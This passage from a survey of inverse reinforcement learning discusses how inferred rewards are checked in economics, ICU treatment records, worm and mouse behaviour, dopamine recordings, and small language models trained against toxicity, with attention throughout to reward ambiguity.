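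People can also use explanations to correct a reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) starts with ranked demonstrations and a reward fitted to them. The learner explains this reward, and the person accepts or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the learner offers alternatives and uses the person's feedback on them, such as a ranking, to help revise the reward.

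Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the need to check what a learned reward depends on with a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian who is walking two dogs. If every person that drivers stopped for in the demonstrations had a dog, the data wouldn't show whether the people or the dogs mattered. If an explanation of the learned reward mentioned only the dogs, a person could correct the reward before the car met someone walking alone. This helps when data are missing, because the person supplies knowledge that the demonstrations lack.

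Mahmud and colleagues report that the method improved learned rewards in five test domains. *Tell me why* (2024) notes that the method works only when people can understand the features. A person could easily reject an explanation that mentions dogs, but not one that mentions the 212th output of a hidden layer. The person also has to know the intended reward, so the method can't be used to learn the reward function of an animal such as a bee.

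The robot could also ask for the demonstrations it needs. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the feature whose importance it is unsure about and then asks a person for demonstrations. The user study compares this with a robot that acts on its current reward and lets the person spot the mistakes. The hypothesis is that naming the feature leads people to give demonstrations that produce a better reward. In the room, the robot would say that it doesn't know whether the key matters, and the person could demonstrate opening the chest and then putting the key down. The robot in the study always names the right feature, so the study doesn't test whether a robot can discover what it doesn't know.

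## Studies of real behaviour with no known reward

In a simulation, the experimenter can compare a fitted reward with the one that produced the behaviour. Nobody can do this with a nurse, a mouse or a taxi driver, so researchers test the reward through its consequences. They usually do one or more of these things:

- Predict behaviour that they kept out of the fitting. Rawat and Rust report that a maximum entropy model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in such a sample.
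- Ask whether the reward agrees with what experts know about the subject.
- Forecast behaviour under changed conditions and see whether the forecast comes true.

A good score on held-out behaviour is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct, since the true reward and the version with the key bonus would score equally well. Experts can reject an implausible reward, but they may accept a wrong one that matches their expectations.

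### How economists handle the problem

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly chooses from a short list of options, such as keeping, selling or replacing a car, and each choice affects what is possible later. The economist looks for the reward that best explains a record of such choices. The choice probabilities have the same soft-optimal form as in IRL, but Rawat and Rust describe several differences in how the two fields interpret and use them:

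| | Dynamic discrete choice | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Why choices look random | The person sees something that the observer doesn't | The agent randomises |
| Main purpose | Forecasting the effects of a change in policy | Training an agent to behave well |
| Model of the dynamics | Usually explicit | Often avoided by using recorded transitions directly |
| Usual response to ambiguity | Fix the reward of one option, or assume a formula with few unknowns | Choose one reward by a rule, such as maximum entropy |

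Economists usually assume that the factors known only to the person making a decision are unrelated from one period to the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say economists make it for computational reasons. It would fail, for example, if a car owner heard a worrying noise every day that was not recorded in the data.

Both fields also tend to assume that people have correct beliefs about what will happen next. Tennis offers a rare chance to check this, because a server's reward, winning the game, is reasonably clear. Anderson and colleagues (2025) used this reward to infer professional servers' beliefs, and they attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

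To remove the ambiguity in the reward, economists often choose an "anchor action" whose reward they treat as known in every state. Doing nothing is a natural candidate, with a reward of zero. The remaining rewards then follow exactly from the choice probabilities. If the anchor is wrong, though, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. In the simplified room, waiting really does earn 0 while the chest is shut, but it earns 1 once the chest is open. An economist who assumed that waiting always earns 0 would get these estimates:

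| Situation | Action | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key, chest shut | either | 0 | 0 |
| Key, chest shut | open chest | 0 | 9 |
| Key, chest shut | wait | 0 | 0 |
| Key, chest open | either | 1 | 0 |

The agent wants the chest to be open, but the estimated reward is for the act of opening it. If the agent could also close the chest, a planner using this reward would open and close it over and over.

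An anchor is more credible when choosing the anchored option ends the process. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of fiction published in episodes, who can stop reading at any point. They assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing from the story afterwards. This let them separate the appeal of the current episode from the wish to find out what happens next.

Economists can also test a model against a real change in conditions. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues for field experiments in which a model estimated from the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is a much harder test than predicting more of the control group's choices, but it checks only the parts of the reward that affect how people respond to the treatment. If the treatment is a lower price, for example, the test could miss an error about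 something unrelated to price.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed that some forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the data. This helps an economist who wants to set a tax, but such forecasts can't be used to identify which of those rewards is the person's own.

### Clinicians treating low blood pressure

Hospital records leave out much of what a doctor sees. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives an example with two treatments. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL implies that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Someone who trusts the doctors more than the records would instead conclude that the records are incomplete.

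The omission can also make an irrelevant variable look important. Suppose that half of patients over 70 have low blood pressure, compared with 10% of younger patients. The doctors then give B to 50% of older patients and 90% of younger ones. At temperature 1, the fitted reward for B minus that for A is log(0.5/0.5) = 0 for older patients and log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for younger ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that the doctors consider age.

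Benac and colleagues don't try to recover the missing information. They assume that the clinicians are close to optimal and ask how much the reward would have to change from patient to patient to make their choices look that way. Their method has two phases:

1. Fit one reward to all patients by a form of maximum causal entropy IRL, using only the recorded variables.
2. Keep that reward fixed and find the smallest adjustments for each patient that explain the remaining choices.

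Each adjustment raises or lowers the reward of a treatment for patient states near one of a set of central points. Its effect fades with distance from that point. A penalty on the total size of the adjustments discourages unnecessary ones.

In simulated navigation tasks, the total roughly tracked the amount of hidden information. It was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact governed a single decision, 1.1 when one fact governed two decisions, and 2.7 when two independent facts governed one decision each.

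Benac and colleagues then applied the method to 1,684 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The patients were aged 18 to 80, stayed at least 24 hours and had dangerously low blood pressure at some point. The records describe each patient hour by hour with 14 clinical variables, including blood pressure, urine output and lactate, plus the time. At each of about 100,000 steps, the clinician could give a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, both or neither. To see how the result changed with the available information, they hid some of the variables from the learner:

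| Variables available to the learner | Choices matched by the shared reward | Choices matched with adjustments | Average total adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Adding weakly predictive variables hardly changed the total, while adding the informative ones cut it by more than half, as one would hope from a measure of missing information.

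The accuracy of about 90% measures fit rather than prediction, because the method uses each patient's decisions to choose that patient's adjustments. The fit is also less impressive because, with 30 central points and four treatments, the method can make 120 adjustments per patient, while the average patient has only about 59 recorded decisions. Benac and colleagues compare the 90% with 50 to 60% for earlier methods on the same task, but the 63.2% from the shared reward seems a fairer comparison.

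The total of 5.6 is also hard to interpret on its own. It depends on the assumed temperature and the form of the adjustments, so Benac and colleagues keep the temperature fixed when they compare totals. More importantly, the method counts every unexplained difference as missing information. If two doctors treat identical patients differently out of habit, that adds to the total just as a missing blood test would.

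The study doesn't claim to show which variables the clinicians value. Its second phase wouldn't correct the false dependence on age in the example above, because that phase keeps the shared reward from the first. A reader could at least take a large total as a warning not to trust that reward. Even with complete records, clinicians might respond to lactate only because it helps them predict organ damage, as the agent in the room responds to the key because it opens the chest.

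### Worms on a temperature gradient

With animals, researchers can intervene as well as observe. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how the roundworm *C. elegans* finds its preferred temperature. They raised worms at 20°C with plenty of food, moved 80 to 150 of them at a time to a plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. Temperatures on the plates ranged from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C. Since 20°C was at a different place on each plate, the researchers could distinguish a preference for 20°C from a preference for one part of the plate.

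They described a worm's state by two variables, the temperature and how fast it was changing. They included the rate of change because earlier research had shown that the AFD sensory neurons respond to it. They left out the worm's position because a worm can't tell where it is on the plate.

Their model assumes that a worm tends to carry on as before and that changing course has a cost:

probability of next state ∝ (probability if the worm just carries on) × exp(value of next state)

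For example, if carrying on would make two states equally likely and one has a value 1 higher than the other, the worm moves to the higher-valued state 73% of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated a value for each combination of temperature and rate of change, penalising large differences between neighbouring combinations. They then calculated the reward from these values.

For well-fed worms, the model's value was highest at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C, the value was higher when the worms were getting warmer, and above 20°C, when they were getting cooler. Other steady temperatures also had high values, which fits the worms' known habit of moving along lines of equal temperature. Worms that had gone hungry at 20°C avoided that temperature and did not favour warming below it and cooling above it.

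Yamaguchi and colleagues checked these results in several ways:

- On held-out data, a model with both variables predicted the worms' movements significantly better than one with temperature alone.
- Simulated worms that followed the fitted model gathered around 20°C, as the real ones had.
- The patterns were stronger in the real data than in 1,000 scrambled versions of it.
- Worms without AFD neurons headed for the cold, and the preference for warming or cooling disappeared. Removing a different pair of temperature-sensing neurons made no obvious difference.

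The last check is especially useful because it doesn't rely on how well the model fits ordinary behaviour. Its result makes it unlikely that the rate of change seemed important only because the researchers had chosen it as a variable.

However, this evidence concerns the value function, not the reward. A worm that cared only about being at 20°C would still place a high value on getting warmer at 17°C, because warming leads to 20°C. The result therefore doesn't show that worms enjoy warming up. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the value function as the worm's strategy and the reward as its preference, and they draw their main conclusions about the strategy.

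The estimated reward also depends on the model's assumption that, by default, a worm's temperature keeps changing at the same rate, with some random variation. A worm's temperature stops changing when it pauses, so if worms often pause for reasons unrelated to temperature, the method could wrongly infer that they prefer steady temperatures.

The fed worms' values peaked at 20°C, while the hungry worms' values dipped there. If the researchers had mixed the two groups without recording which worms had eaten, the fitted values would have described neither group.

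### Mice that seem to change their goals

An animal's needs can also change during a recording. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) allows for this by fitting several rewards. A small neural network uses the animal's earlier states and actions to estimate which reward is active at each step.

Sheng and colleagues used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 locations, one of which supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. They worked with 238 runs of 500 steps each. The state was the mouse's location, and each reward could take any value for each combination of location and action.

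With three rewards, the model produced one pattern of movement towards the water, one towards the entrance and one with no clear destination, which Sheng and colleagues call exploration. The estimated switches tended to coincide with visits to the water or the entrance. On held-out runs, the average log-probability of the mouse's actions was −0.65. The best earlier model, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), scored −0.73. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for the action the mouse took.

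These predictions don't show that mice have three goals, because the score kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added more rewards:

| Number of rewards | Held-out log-probability | Typical probability of the observed action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.76 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −0.59 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.55 | 0.58 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 0.59 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three rewards partly because the task has two obvious goals, finding water and going home, and partly to allow comparison with earlier work. They also argue that adding more rewards eventually splits the runs into pieces that nobody can name. These reasons are sensible, but they come from prior knowledge of mice and a preference for readable results.

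A variable missing from the state could explain at least some of the switching. A mouse with a constant desire for water would still leave after drinking, because no more water is available for 90 seconds. If the state records only the mouse's location, the model can represent the departure only as a change of goal. Ke and colleagues found that models of animal behaviour improve when rewards and policies can depend on the past. This suggests that the current location alone is not enough, but the missing variable could be the mouse's thirst, its knowledge of when water will return or something else.

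For each goal, Sheng and colleagues map the preferred action at each location and how strongly the model favours it. These maps summarise behaviour. Because the rewards can depend freely on location and action, potential shaping could change the rewards completely without changing the maps.

Some researchers limit this ambiguity by restricting the variables that the reward can depend on. *MA-UITD* (2026) studies pairs of mice that have to reach the same place to obtain a reward, where one mouse tends to lead and the other to follow. The paper notes that an animal's reward could depend on arbitrary variables, which would leave the problem "severely underconstrained". The method therefore allows the reward only three separate components: the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them.

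With this choice of features, a fitted preference for being close to the partner may not mean that a mouse values company for its own sake. The mice receive a reward only if they end up in the same place, so closeness could be a means of getting the reward. The three components also can't directly represent a preference for both mice being in the reward zone, so a mouse with that preference could appear to want company.

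### Checking a reward against dopamine

Researchers can check fitted rewards against brain activity as well as behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits rewards to the behaviour of mice that explored an arena freely, without any reward from the experimenters, and compares the fitted rewards with the animals' dopamine levels. The average fitted reward and the average dopamine level had a correlation of around 0.3, so a linear relationship accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

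A much stronger correlation wouldn't necessarily identify the reward either. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that dopamine reflects reward prediction error, meaning how much better things turn out than the animal expected. In reinforcement learning, this is

prediction error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The prediction error equals the true reward plus potential shaping that uses the value function as the potential. For the soft-optimal agent in the simplified room, it is the same as the reward that sets V to zero, under which picking up the key earns more than a step with the chest open. A fitted reward could therefore match a perfect recording of prediction errors without showing that the agent wants the chest open. Researchers would need to separate out the part of the dopamine signal that comes from the animal's expectations before using the signal to check the reward.

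### Language models trained against toxicity

Researchers can train a language model on an objective they choose and then test whether IRL recovers it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic text and rewarded the language models for text that the classifier judged less toxic. They then tried to infer the reward from the models' outputs.

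Their method is related to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. It pairs a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic output from the original model for the same prompt. It summarises each output by the original model's internal activations, then fits a weighted sum of those activations to score the non-toxic output higher. A pair scored in the wrong order counts twice as heavily as one scored in the right order.

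They first tried the method on 500 short sentences that ended in either a toxic or a harmless adjective. The fitted reward had a precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.90, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. In the full experiment, the fitted rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. New models trained on these rewards matched or outperformed the originals on toxicity tests.

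At the end of training, both fitted rewards were slightly better at recognising toxic text than the classifier that supplied the true reward. This is useful for filtering text, but it isn't evidence that the true reward was recovered accurately, because a perfect copy would make the same mistakes as the classifier.

The method used outputs that someone had already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, which an observer wouldn't normally have. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pairs might do just as well without learning anything about the model's objective. When Joselowitz and colleagues left out the toxic examples in the small test, precision fell to 0.64. Adding more toxic examples improved the results, but adding non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones made them worse. As with the demonstrations in the room, the contrast between examples seems to matter more than their number.

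Joselowitz and colleagues report that their approach also leaves the reward ambiguous. One ambiguity is the scale of the weights. Their fitting rule always favours a wider gap between correctly ordered outputs, so if most pairs are in the right order, multiplying all the weights by ten improves the measured fit. Only a limit on the weights determines their scale.

A more serious ambiguity is that a reader can't tell from the weights whether the reward depends on toxicity, output length or both. If the toxic outputs also happen to be shorter, the fitted reward could favour long outputs and still classify most text correctly. Joselowitz and colleagues argue that a linear reward is readable because each feature has a clear meaning. That would be true of features such as the number of insults, but the activations they used are unlabelled.

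Because the true reward is available here, researchers could test for this directly by scoring long toxic outputs and short harmless ones with both rewards and checking whether the two still agree, but this would test only one contrast. Joselowitz and colleagues also designed the training to keep outputs relevant to the prompt, and pairs sorted by toxicity provide little evidence about relevance. An auditor who didn't know a model's training objective would have to guess which contrasts to examine, and could easily miss an objective that none of them involved.
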